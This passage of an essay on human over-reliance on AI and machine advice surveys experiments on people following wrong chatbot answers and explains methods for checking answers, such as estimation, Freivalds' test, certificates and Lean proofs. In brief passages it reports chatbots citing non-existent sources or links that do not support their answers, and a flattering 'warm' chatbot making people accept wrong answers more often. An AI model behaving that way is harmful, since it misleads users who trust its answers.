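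The figure of 79.8 per cent overstates the harm, because people often think of the tempting wrong answer without any help. Those who worked alone got 45.8 per cent of the questions right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right when it was accurate and 31.5 per cent when it was not, so a faulty chatbot lowered scores by 14.3 percentage points. This average includes questions on which they never opened the chat. If the chatbot made no difference to those, the whole loss came from the 52.8 per cent of questions on which they did consult it, and the loss on those questions was about 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528). People followed about 80 of every 100 wrong answers they read, but by this estimate only about 27 of the 100 replaced an answer that would have been right.

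The same figures show how accurate a chatbot has to be before access to it improves people's results. Let q be the share of questions on which it is right. Access then helps if

71.0 × q + 31.5 × (1 − q) > 45.8,

which is true when q is above about 0.36. A chatbot that was wrong on six questions in ten would still have raised the average slightly, provided people went on following it at the same rate. This threshold is so low because people did badly on these questions by themselves. On an easier test, where they had more right answers to lose, the chatbot would have to be much better.

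Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence, which they rated at 77 per cent on average, compared with 65 per cent among those who worked alone. Their confidence did not fall significantly as they received more wrong answers, so they had little sense of when the chatbot had misled them.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, meaning that a person adopts a machine's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it, as with a pocket calculator. The experiments measured this difference only indirectly, because the researchers counted following a wrong answer as surrender even though the person might have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing. The results are therefore better evidence that people accept wrong answers than that they do so without thinking.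 Shaw and Nave add that surrender is not always irrational.

### Giving up "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave did not measure how often people who did not know the answer declined to give one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) focused on this in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, which reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo* and the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. They picked details that people seldom write about online, so that a language model would probably make up an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

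In the first experiment, 314 people answered the questions, some with the option of asking the model. Those without it declined to answer 36 per cent of the time, and those with it only 6 per cent. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of the requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 new people, using recorded answers. This time people declined 44 per cent of the time without the model and 3 per cent with it. Whether people asked for the advice made little difference. In the last experiment it appeared automatically, and when no money was at stake, people declined 35 per cent of the time without it and 1 per cent with it.

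People gave more answers with the advice, but fewer correct ones. In the last three experiments, the groups with no money at stake answered correctly 27.5 per cent of the time without advice and 9.2 per cent with it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100.

The model usually got these questions wrong, so people gained almost nothing from using it. Yet they nearly stopped saying "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that this change cannot be "sensible delegation to a reliable tool". The tool was unreliable on these questions, but whether relying on it was sensible depends on what the user had reason to believe about it. Somebody who has had many good answers from chatbots may reasonably expect another, and cannot see that a researcher picked this question because the model fails on it.

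The fall in accuracy also doesn't show how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on Monica's vehicle but were often right about the rest. People who followed one of those models just as readily would probably have scored higher than people without advice. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually correct. They probably would, to a similar degree, since people who cannot tell that advice is wrong have no reason to treat it differently from correct advice.

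The loss of right answers is harder to dismiss. Access to the model was assigned at random, so both groups should have known about the same amount about films. If 27.5 per cent of responses were right without the model and 9.2 per cent were right with it, the advice must have prevented at least 18 right answers in every 100 responses. Some people may have remembered the colour of the turtle but given the model's answer instead, which would be automation bias. Others may have read the model's answer before trying to remember.

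### Money, feedback and time

LaCour and colleagues repeated their calculator experiment with 122 students and offered twelve five-dollar gift cards, to be drawn among the top 15 per cent. These students did better on the numeracy tests than the earlier ones, but they were no more suspicious of the calculator (53 out of 96 for the subtraction and 28 out of 94 for the division). This suggests that people may not accept wrong answers in experiments just because nothing depends on them.

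Payment for each answer had more effect in the film experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues paid some people ten cents for a right answer, took away ten cents for a wrong one, and left the total unchanged for "I don't know". When a reminder of this rule appeared with every question, people with access to the model asked for its advice on average 4.53 times out of six instead of 5.27. They also declined to answer 8 per cent of the time instead of 2, and their accuracy rose from 11 to 16 per cent. Payment did not improve the accuracy of people without the model, which suggests that it made the others more willing to overrule the advice. But it did not come close to undoing the advice's effect. Under the same rule, people without the advice declined to answer 41 per cent of the time and got 27 per cent right.

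The largest improvement came when Shaw and Nave told 238 people immediately after each answer whether it was right. Each right answer also earned them 20 cents and an entry in a 20-dollar lottery. These people rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent in a control group of 212. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, 92.2 per cent of the time instead of 87.6, so over-reliance and under-reliance both fell. The experiment does not show whether the money or the feedback was responsible. Feedback is a likely candidate because the other payment schemes had weaker results, although their tasks were different.

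Even people who had both money and feedback did worse when the chatbot was wrong (45.5 per cent correct) than on a question for which they had no chatbot (64.2 per cent correct). Immediate feedback is also rare outside a laboratory. A voter who asks a chatbot whether a minister has contradicted herself gets no message a moment later telling her she was wrong to believe the answer.

In another experiment by Shaw and Nave, with 485 people, time pressure made people less accurate but had little effect on how often they followed the chatbot's wrong answers. Those with 30 seconds for each question followed them 72.3 per cent of the time, and those with unlimited time did so 74.6 per cent of the time.

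None of these experiments put much at risk. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, blames over-reliance on automated systems for harm ranging from false legal accusations to deaths. People may be more careful when they know that so much depends on them, but the evidence from pilots is mixed. Mosier and colleagues tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may simply be more inclined to feel accountable.

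### When people turn away from machines

Other experiments have found people too reluctant to use machines. In *Algorithm aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let some people watch a statistical model make forecasts before they chose between the model and a human forecaster. People who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human. They would have made better forecasts by choosing the model despite its errors, so this is under-reliance.

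Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported a seemingly opposite result in *Algorithm appreciation*. People estimating a quantity or making a forecast gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two findings are compatible, because people may start with a high opinion of a machine and lose it when they see a mistake. Hoogovens' operators changed in the opposite direction, interfering too much at first and too little later.

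In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people who got feedback rejected fewer of a chatbot's right answers, so seeing mistakes doesn't always cause aversion. Aversion would have made them reject more of the right answers as well as the wrong ones. One possible reason is that they could judge each answer separately by working through the puzzle again, while a person choosing between forecasters has to accept or reject the model as a whole.

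In the experiment with the time limit, 170 of the 485 people consulted the chatbot once or never, and they did about as well as people without one. Those who used it more often trusted AI more and enjoyed hard thinking less, but did not score lower on a short intelligence test. An average rate of over-reliance among people who consult a machine leaves out those who avoid its wrong answers, along with its right ones, by not consulting it.

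People don't usually follow advice closely. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved only about a third of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's, though averaging the two would have served them better. But many people had no estimate of their own to defend on the film questions. This may partly explain why they deferred so much to the model, though it does not explain the right answers they lost.

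### Does knowledge protect?

The early critics thought people relied too much on machines out of ignorance, which suggests education as a remedy. Knowledge of the subject does help in some of these experiments. In all three of LaCour and colleagues' studies, students who scored higher on numeracy tests were more likely to become suspicious of a false result. But they were no less likely to use the calculator, so their knowledge helped only after they had seen the answer, and only if something about it caught their attention.

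People who did better on Shaw and Nave's intelligence test followed fewer of the chatbot's wrong answers. Those who enjoyed hard thinking were also more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, though in the first experiment this was not clearly because they rejected its advice more often after reading it. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers, and this link was stronger than the other two. These are correlations, so they don't show that lowering people's trust would make them better at spotting errors. Lower trust might only make them reject more answers, both right and wrong.

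Experts also defer to machines, even though they know the subject far better than any of these volunteers. Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong suggestions from a decision-support program significantly reduced the accuracy of radiologists reading mammograms, whatever their level of experience. The less experienced seemed more inclined to follow the program. By contrast, one of Mosier's studies found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. Long experience with equipment that nearly always works may teach pilots to stop watching it, which would counteract the benefit of knowing more about flying.

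Experts can also rely too little on machines. Logg, Minson and Moore found that professionals who regularly made forecasts gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. An expert may reject a machine's advice because she sees an error in it, or because she thinks too highly of her own judgement.

There is less evidence on whether knowing about AI itself helps. Live Science's *The more that people use AI* describes a study from Aalto University in Finland in which people who worked with AI overestimated how well they had done, regardless of their ability. According to the article's headline, heavier users overestimated themselves more. This does not mean they accepted more wrong answers, but it is a reason to doubt that familiarity with chatbots makes people cautious. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether teaching people how and when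 language models fail would make them more willing to say "I don't know".

A user may also not know how often a machine errs. The students in Skitka's experiments knew that their aid was fallible. They guessed on average that 82 per cent of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94 per cent, yet they obeyed most of the wrong ones. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions did obey fewer of them, according to the report's table of correlations (−0.44), although the report's text describes the opposite relation. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds, much as Wiener would have expected of his gadget worshippers.

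Skitka then tried several remedies on 144 other students, some flying alone and some in pairs. Skitka told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the instruments, and a second group that they had to. A third group also had to check, and was taught that people tend to over-rely on such aids, what two kinds of error this causes and how to avoid them. On average, the first group obeyed 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59, or 43 per cent. Only the third group's improvement was statistically reliable, and the lesson about over-reliance had no effect on omission errors. Neither having a second crew member nor adding the word "Verify" to every instruction helped.

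## What counts as a check, and when checking is easier than doing the work

Skitka could tell her students to check their aid because the simulator had accurate gauges that took only a moment to read. Users of most machines have no such gauges, so whether they should check more depends on what checks they can make and which errors those checks would reveal.

A check is any procedure that could show a machine's claim to be wrong without simply taking the machine's word. Asking a chatbot whether it is sure and believing the reply is therefore not a check. Checks differ widely in what the user has to do.

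| Check | What the user needs | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redoing the work | The skill and time for the task, or a second program | Slips in the machine's working | Mistakes common to both attempts, such as a misread question |
| Rough estimation | A sense of what size the answer should be | Answers that are far too large or small | Small errors |
| Tracing a source | Access to the source | Invented or misquoted sources | Errors in the source, and facts the machine left out |
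| Testing for inconsistency | Two or more statements to compare | Statements that cannot all be true | False statements that fit together |
| Confirming a certificate | The certificate and a simple procedure | Wrong answers to the question as put | A badly put question |
| Consulting a track record | Results on similar questions | A machine that is often wrong | The particular answers that are wrong |
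| Asking a second party | Somebody competent to ask | Errors that the second party does not share | Errors that both make |

The students whose calculator gave false results could have caught one error by estimating. When they divided a bill of 6,766 dollars by 12, the calculator showed 648. But 12 × 600 is 7,200, which is more than the bill, so the answer has to be below 600. A false result of 570 would have passed this test, and a student would have had to multiply it by 12 to find the mistake.

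Redoing the work is more thorough, and a second program can do it where a person can't. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) concerns the conjecture that three consecutive numbers are never all "powerful". A number is powerful if each of its prime factors divides it at least twice, as is true of both eight and nine. The researchers computed their lists of powerful numbers with two independently written programs, which agreed in all 3,524 comparisons. A slip in either program would probably have caused a disagreement, but if the researchers had put the same wrong definition of "powerful" into both, the comparisons would not have revealed it.

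Tracing a source takes less skill. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports on an audit of biomedical papers, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University. The audit found that about one paper in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a publication that did not exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. Anyone who looks for such a publication will fail to find it.

A genuine source can also disprove a claim. Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that the company's model GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, replied that the model had only found published solutions he had missed. Tracing the solutions to those papers showed that they were not new, but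 did not affect whether they were correct.

### Finding and confirming

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. To find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, a person can try dividing it by each prime in turn, and will succeed on the twenty-third attempt, with 83. Someone who is given 83 and 97 can confirm the answer with one multiplication, whether it came from a mathematician, a computer or a lucky guess.

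As a number gets larger, factoring it quickly becomes much harder than multiplying its factors together. A computer can multiply two primes of several hundred digits almost instantly, but nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on this difficulty.

How easy an answer is to confirm can depend on whether it is yes or no. The pair 83 and 97 is a certificate for the claim that 8,051 can be split into smaller factors. It is harder to show that 8,053 cannot be split this way, because a doubter who knows only how to divide has to try all 24 primes up to 89 before she can be sure. Mathematicians have devised certificates for prime numbers too, but these take more explaining than a multiplication.

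For many tasks, no shortcut can settle whether an answer is right, but a quick test may catch most mistakes. Casting out nines is an old test of this kind for arithmetic. To check that 83 × 97 = 8,051, you add up the digits of each number being multiplied, and keep adding until a single digit is left. For 83 this gives 11 and then 2, and for 97 it gives 16 and then 7. You then multiply the two results to get 14, which reduces to 5. The digits of 8,051 also add up to 14 and reduce to 5, so the product passes. If the two had differed, the multiplication would have been wrong. The method works because 10, 100, 1,000 and so on all leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 9, so a number leaves the same remainder as the sum of its digits.

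Passing this check proves much less than failing it. The check misses any error that is a multiple of nine, which would be about one error in nine if errors were random. But people often swap two digits, and that always changes a number by a multiple of nine. If the correct product is 8,051, the false product 8,501 therefore passes, as does 80,510, which has an extra zero. An estimate of 80 × 100 = 8,000 exposes the extra zero but perhaps not the swapped digits. A similar method that uses 11 instead of 9 catches any swap of two different neighbouring digits.

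A person who knows some arithmetic can apply these tests to a calculator in about a minute, without knowing anything about electronics or even why the tests work.

### Checking a program's answer with another program

The computer scientists Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan extended this idea to software in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Programmers usually test a program before releasing it, but good test results don't show that a later answer is correct. Blum and Kannan proposed a checker that runs alongside the program and tests each answer as the program gives it.

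Call the program P, the question x and the answer P(x). The checker may put further questions to P, and it may toss coins. The user chooses a number k, and the checker must meet two conditions:

- if P is right on every question, the checker accepts P(x) with a probability of at least 1 − 1/2<sup>k</sup>;
- if P(x) is wrong, the checker rejects it with a probability of at least 1 − 1/2<sup>k</sup>.

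If a program is right on the input being checked but wrong on another, the checker may either accept the answer or report a bug. Blum and Kannan also required the checker to take less time than any known program for the task. This stops the checker from redoing the work and makes it less likely to repeat the program's mistake.

The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds had already found a test of this kind in the 1970s, for multiplying matrices. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Take

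A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]],

where each inner bracket is a row. To get an entry of the product, one goes along a row of A and down a column of B, multiplies the numbers in pairs and adds the results. The bottom right entry should be 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. Suppose a program gives the product as

C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]],

which is wrong in that entry only. Freivalds' test tosses a coin for each column of C to make a list r of zeros and ones. It multiplies B by r, then A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is the true product, the two sides agree for every r. Here there are four possible lists:

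| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | agree |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | agree |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | differ |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | differ |

Two of the four lists expose the error, so a single round catches it half the time. For a false product of any size, the chance is at least a half. If an entry in C is wrong, the possible lists can be grouped into pairs that differ only in the position for that entry's column. Switching from one list in a pair to the other changes the difference between A(Br) and Cr, in the wrong entry's row, by exactly the amount of the error. That difference can't be zero for both lists, so at least one list in every pair exposes the error.

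Each further round at least halves the risk of missing an error, so after 20 rounds the risk is at most 1 in 1,048,576. A correct product always passes. Each round needs new coin tosses that the program can't predict. If the test always used (1, 0), the false C above would pass every time.

The test saves a lot of work when the matrices are large. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices by the school method takes a billion multiplications. One round of the test takes at most three million, so 20 rounds take at most 60 million.

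One of Blum and Kannan's checkers tests a program that decides whether two networks of dots and lines have the same pattern, merely arranged differently. If they do, a list matching the dots of one to the dots of the other is a certificate. An answer that they differ is harder to check because it has no obvious certificate. The checker therefore picks one of the two networks by tossing a coin, rearranges it at random, and asks the program whether the result has the same pattern as the first network. If the two networks differ, a correct program will always answer correctly. If they are the same, the program can't tell which one was rearranged, so its answer has only a one-in-two chance of matching the coin toss.

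### Answers that come with their own evidence

In *Certifying Algorithms* (2011), Ross McConnell, Kurt Mehlhorn, Stefan Näher and Pascal Schweitzer argued that programmers should put more of the burden on the original program by writing it to supply a certificate with every answer.

One standard problem in this field amounts to making a seating plan. A host has two tables and a list of pairs of guests who can't stand each other, and she asks a program whether she can keep every such pair apart. If the answer is yes, the certificate is the plan, which she can check against her list. If the answer is no, the certificate is a ring of an odd number of guests in which each can't stand the next. No plan can work, because guests around the ring would have to alternate between the tables, and with an odd number the last would end up at the same table as the first, whom he can't stand either.

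The host has to understand why an odd ring rules out a plan, but not how the program found the ring. Michie wanted programs whose workings a person could follow, whereas a certificate protects the user even if nobody can follow the program. A faulty program can still attach a bad certificate to a right answer, and the host will then reject that answer. But she won't accept a wrong answer as long as she checks the certificate correctly and gave the program the right list of quarrels.

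### Proofs that a computer has checked

A mathematical proof is also a certificate, though it can take experts years to confirm one. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs. A person or another program writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in Lean's formal language, and a small core called the kernel checks whether each step follows by the rules. Readers therefore do not have to trust whoever wrote the proof. *Formalizing Flag Algebras in Lean* (2026) uses certificates that come from outside Lean, and explains that a faulty one can make the check fail but cannot produce a false theorem.

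The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. Lean's kernel checks only validity, and users still have to look for gaps. A proof may depend on an extra axiom or on a step marked "sorry", a placeholder for something nobody has proved yet. One command lists everything a proof assumes, which should be at most three standard axioms.

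The Lean manual treats unreviewed AI proofs as potentially malicious. For high-risk cases, it recommends that the user write the theorem statement herself and run the proof through independently developed checkers. She must still assume that Lean's logic is sound, that the checkers don't share a bug, and that the theorem she wrote is the one she meant.

Course notes from MIT call the last of these "specification risk". Suppose a programmer wants to prove that her program sorts lists, and states the theorem as "the output is always in order". A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy this theorem. The proof would be valid, and only someone who knew what sorting was for would see the problem.

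Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50 per cent chance of settling. They removed 13 as unsuitable. The model's estimates implied that it would settle about 54 of the remaining 87, but it settled nine.

For two of the 13 they removed, the model had correctly answered the question as the researchers wrote it, but not as the mathematicians behind it had meant it. In one, the researchers' wording allowed a certain number to be zero, so an equation imposed no real condition. Lean accepted both proofs. The researchers had also used one model to translate each formal statement back into English and another to compare the translation with the original question. This procedure found two slips in an earlier draft but passed all the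 final versions, including the two misworded questions, presumably because it could not detect a fault that was already in the written question.

A formal proof can also differ from the ordinary-language proof it is meant to translate. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, along with a false proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean. It returned a proof with the right factors, and Lean accepted it. The result confirms the theorem but doesn't support the written proof.

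Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a much more important case. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and published a 166-page manuscript and a Lean proof. One estimate in the manuscript relies on four extra derivatives of a function, while its closest counterpart in Lean needs five. Another estimate has a different bound and a different argument in the Lean version. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the manuscript is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem is therefore better supported than the manuscript that people have to read.

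A certificate can justify believing an answer without giving anybody the ideas behind it. The paper is hard to read, and James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that extracting any human understanding from the proof had been very difficult, although mathematicians believed it to be correct. The chess masters who lost to Thompson's table were in much the same position as the mathematicians.

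### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 problems. Most of the work came from a model it had not released. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two took from it. OpenAI revised 14 more.

In late November, about 42 per cent of the main results had a formal proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the manuscripts to turn out to be correct or repairable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly worried about the majority without a Lean proof.

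Readers have to check those by older methods. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a prominent advocate of Lean, looked at thirty manuscripts close to his own field, number theory. He found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the verified ones first. Experts would then have had less to read, because with a Lean proof they can concentrate on the theorem and its definitions instead of every line of the argument.

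Specialists still have to read the formal statement, and a lay person can't do it for them. She may be able to run Lean on her own computer and confirm that it accepts a proof about the Riemann zeta function, but she won't know whether the formal statement matches the one described in the newspapers. She depends on a specialist for that, much as Hardwig's layman depended on his doctor, although the specialist has less to vouch for because Lean has checked the proof.

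A track record would help her judge the manuscripts that lack Lean proofs, but OpenAI has published only part of one. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Even then, the record would show how often the model presented a proof as correct, and outsiders would still have to find out how many of those proofs were right.

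A proof also cannot serve as a certificate for people who have not seen it. In late October OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundations of particle physics, exists in the mathematician's sense. The Hindustan Times article reports that the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Until the proof is released, everyone else can rely only on the announcement and the reputation of the people involved.

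### Claims without a certificate

Most answers that citizens get from machines are even harder to check than 83 × 97. A patient who gets a diagnosis from a chatbot has no simple way to confirm it. A biopsy might confirm or rule it out, but that requires a surgeon and a laboratory, and many illnesses have no decisive test.

A forecast can't be confirmed on the day it is made, and often can't be confirmed later either. If a program gives a 70 per cent chance of rain and the day stays dry, that doesn't show the forecast was wrong. Somebody has to collect a hundred such forecasts and see whether it rained on about seventy of those days, and this gives only the program's track record.

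A reader can check a news summary for invented claims by tracing each sentence to an article. But to find what the summary left out, she would have to read the articles themselves, and then she would hardly need the summary.

Some researchers have tried to apply formal certificates to less tidy subjects. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) describes a system in which a machine-learning program scores how well things match the elements of a patent claim, and Lean certifies conclusions drawn from the scores. The certificate doesn't cover the scores themselves, so a bad score can lead to a wrong conclusion that is still certified. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a similar limit for rules about what an AI system may do. A certificate can show that an action satisfied the programmers' definition of "the file belongs to the user",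 but only a person can judge whether that definition captures what ownership means in practice.

The voter who asks a chatbot whether a minister has contradicted herself is a little better off than the patient, because two dated quotations from the chatbot are a partial certificate. The voter still has to decide whether the minister meant the same thing by "taxes" both times.

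## How people check chatbot answers, and how well it works

A voter who gets two dated quotations from a chatbot could look both up in a few minutes. Many people say they check answers this way. The results are less reassuring when researchers watch what people do on their screens and test whether it leads them to the right answer.

### What people say they do

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. The sample matched the census on age, gender, race, region and income. Three of the five researchers work at Google, which makes chatbots. Seventy per cent of respondents thought generative AI made mistakes at least sometimes, and 2 per cent thought it never did.

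People answered an open question about whether they checked the results, and if so why and how. Of the 890 who gave usable answers, 75 per cent said they checked at least sometimes, including 13 per cent who said they always did. Another 24 per cent said they checked rarely or never. Someone who checks one answer in fifty could be among the 75 per cent, so the figure does not show what share of answers people check. People may also overstate how careful they are.

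The most common method, mentioned by 25 per cent, was to compare the answer with other sources, usually with a search engine. Some opened the links that came with the answer, and a few asked a second chatbot or a person who knew the subject. People checked because the matter was important, it was for work, or a mistake would embarrass them. Eleven per cent said they checked when an answer looked suspicious or contradicted something they knew. Kelley and colleagues warn that such people may miss errors that look plausible, as most of the students with the false calculator did.

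People who did not check answers often said that they used chatbots only for unimportant things, or that they trusted them. One reasoned that the chatbot "has access to the entire internet". Others had checked at first and stopped because the answers kept being right, which is sensible if the later questions are no harder. Some objected to the effort, which is fair when an answer takes as long to confirm as to find. One wrote that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI", and asked for quick and easy ways to check them.

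Scientists who write their own programs can check a chatbot's code by running it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 written accounts by researchers, each describing one recent task. In 53 per cent of them, the researcher ran the code. Only 3 per cent mentioned automated tests, and 2 per cent mentioned a review by somebody else. A program can run without crashing and still compute the wrong average. The researchers' confidence in their ability to judge the output was not reliably related to the checks they reported, but it was higher among those who had more confidence in the tool or in themselves.

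### Some always check and some never do

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded people's behaviour instead of asking about it. Their 199 participants answered six factual multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer and a button that opened a Google search. For every participant, three of the chatbot's answers were right and three were wrong. A browser extension logged the pages participants opened.

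Of the 199 people, 82 looked at web pages other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Whether people looked elsewhere hardly depended on the question. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere, and people who thought a question was hard for a chatbot were more likely to. But people were no more likely to look elsewhere when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. This would be expected if wrong answers look just like right ones, as premise 2 of the critics' argument implies.

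These people probably checked more than most users do. They had agreed to install tracking software, the researchers were paying them, and the search button was in front of them. Most people who started the survey dropped out when they learned about the tracking.

Some participants had a warm chatbot, which gave the same answers with emojis and opened with "Amazing question!". Warmth did not affect how often people checked, but it roughly doubled the odds that they would choose the chatbot's answer when it was wrong. Yazan and colleagues stress that the effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers, but their estimate for right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed significance. Warmth may therefore make people agree with the chatbot more, whether it is right or wrong. Warmth had no significant effect on how many questions people got right when the chatbot was wrong,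 perhaps because those who rejected its answer could still pick one of two other wrong options.

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a button could prompt people to check a chatbot's answers. The researchers told 477 people they were helping to test a health assistant, which then gave each person false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

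*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment with four groups. One group saw only a small icon warning of possible errors. Two groups had a button that showed whether evidence supported the answer. One of these had to press it before continuing, while the other could choose whether to press it. The fourth group had neither the icon nor the button. Nearly half of those with a choice pressed the button. Trust fell only among people who pressed the button, not among those who saw only the icon.

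People who chose to press the button may already have been more doubtful, so their lower trust is weaker evidence that the button reduces trust than a similar fall among people who had to press it. The assistant also never gave a correct answer, so the experiment cannot show whether such a button would make people reject correct answers too.

Many chatbots always display a warning that they can make mistakes. Kelley and colleagues' respondents preferred wording that told them to verify the results, and some wanted to know how to do so. Their preference and Liao and Sundar's icon are both reasons to doubt that a bare warning does much, although people do not always act on wording they like.

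### Links that do not support the answer

Many chatbots now search the web and attach links to their answers, which should make their sources easy to trace. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) describes a way to test these links. The method splits an answer into single statements, then checks whether the cited page supports each statement and whether that page is credible.

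*News Integrity in AI Assistants* is an international study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists judged more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists came from 22 organisations and did the work in June and July 2025, according to the toolkit that accompanies the study. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers and a significant problem with sources in 31 per cent. About a fifth of the answers had major errors of fact.

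The 31 per cent is an average across four assistants with very different results. Gemini had a significant sourcing problem in 72 per cent of its answers, and each of the others in fewer than 25 per cent. If all four answered the same number of questions, the other three averaged (4 × 31 − 72) ÷ 3, or about 17 per cent. The judges were well qualified, but their employers compete with chatbots for an audience and had an interest in the result. The assistants they tested are also more than a year old. Markowska (2026) reports in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* that a Polish replication presented in January 2026 gave similar results.

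Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* describes a smaller test that checked individual links. Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor at the University of Quebec at Montreal, spent a month asking seven chatbots for the five most important news events in Québec, with the exact address of at least one article for each. Only 311 of the 839 results led to an actual article, and in only 142, or 17 per cent of all results, did the article match the chatbot's summary. Roy made these judgements alone and about news from one province, so the figure may not hold elsewhere.

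A working link to an article that does not support the chatbot's answer is worse than a dead link, because it may reassure people who do not click on it. A dead link does little harm, because anyone who clicks on it can see that it confirms nothing.

Few people seem to check chatbot answers. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. People in Yazan and colleagues' experiment did check, but links the chatbot supplied made up 1 per cent of the pages they visited, not counting AI tools. They used the search button or found pages on their own instead. This may work better than following the chatbot's links, because a chatbot that has misread the evidence may also have picked the wrong pages to cite.

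Even a link that supports the answer may lead to a bad source. Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports an example found by the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF). A set of true statements can also mislead. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes audits in which chatbots got facts right but failed on context and judgement. Tracing each statement to its source would not have revealed these failures.

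### Passages and explanations

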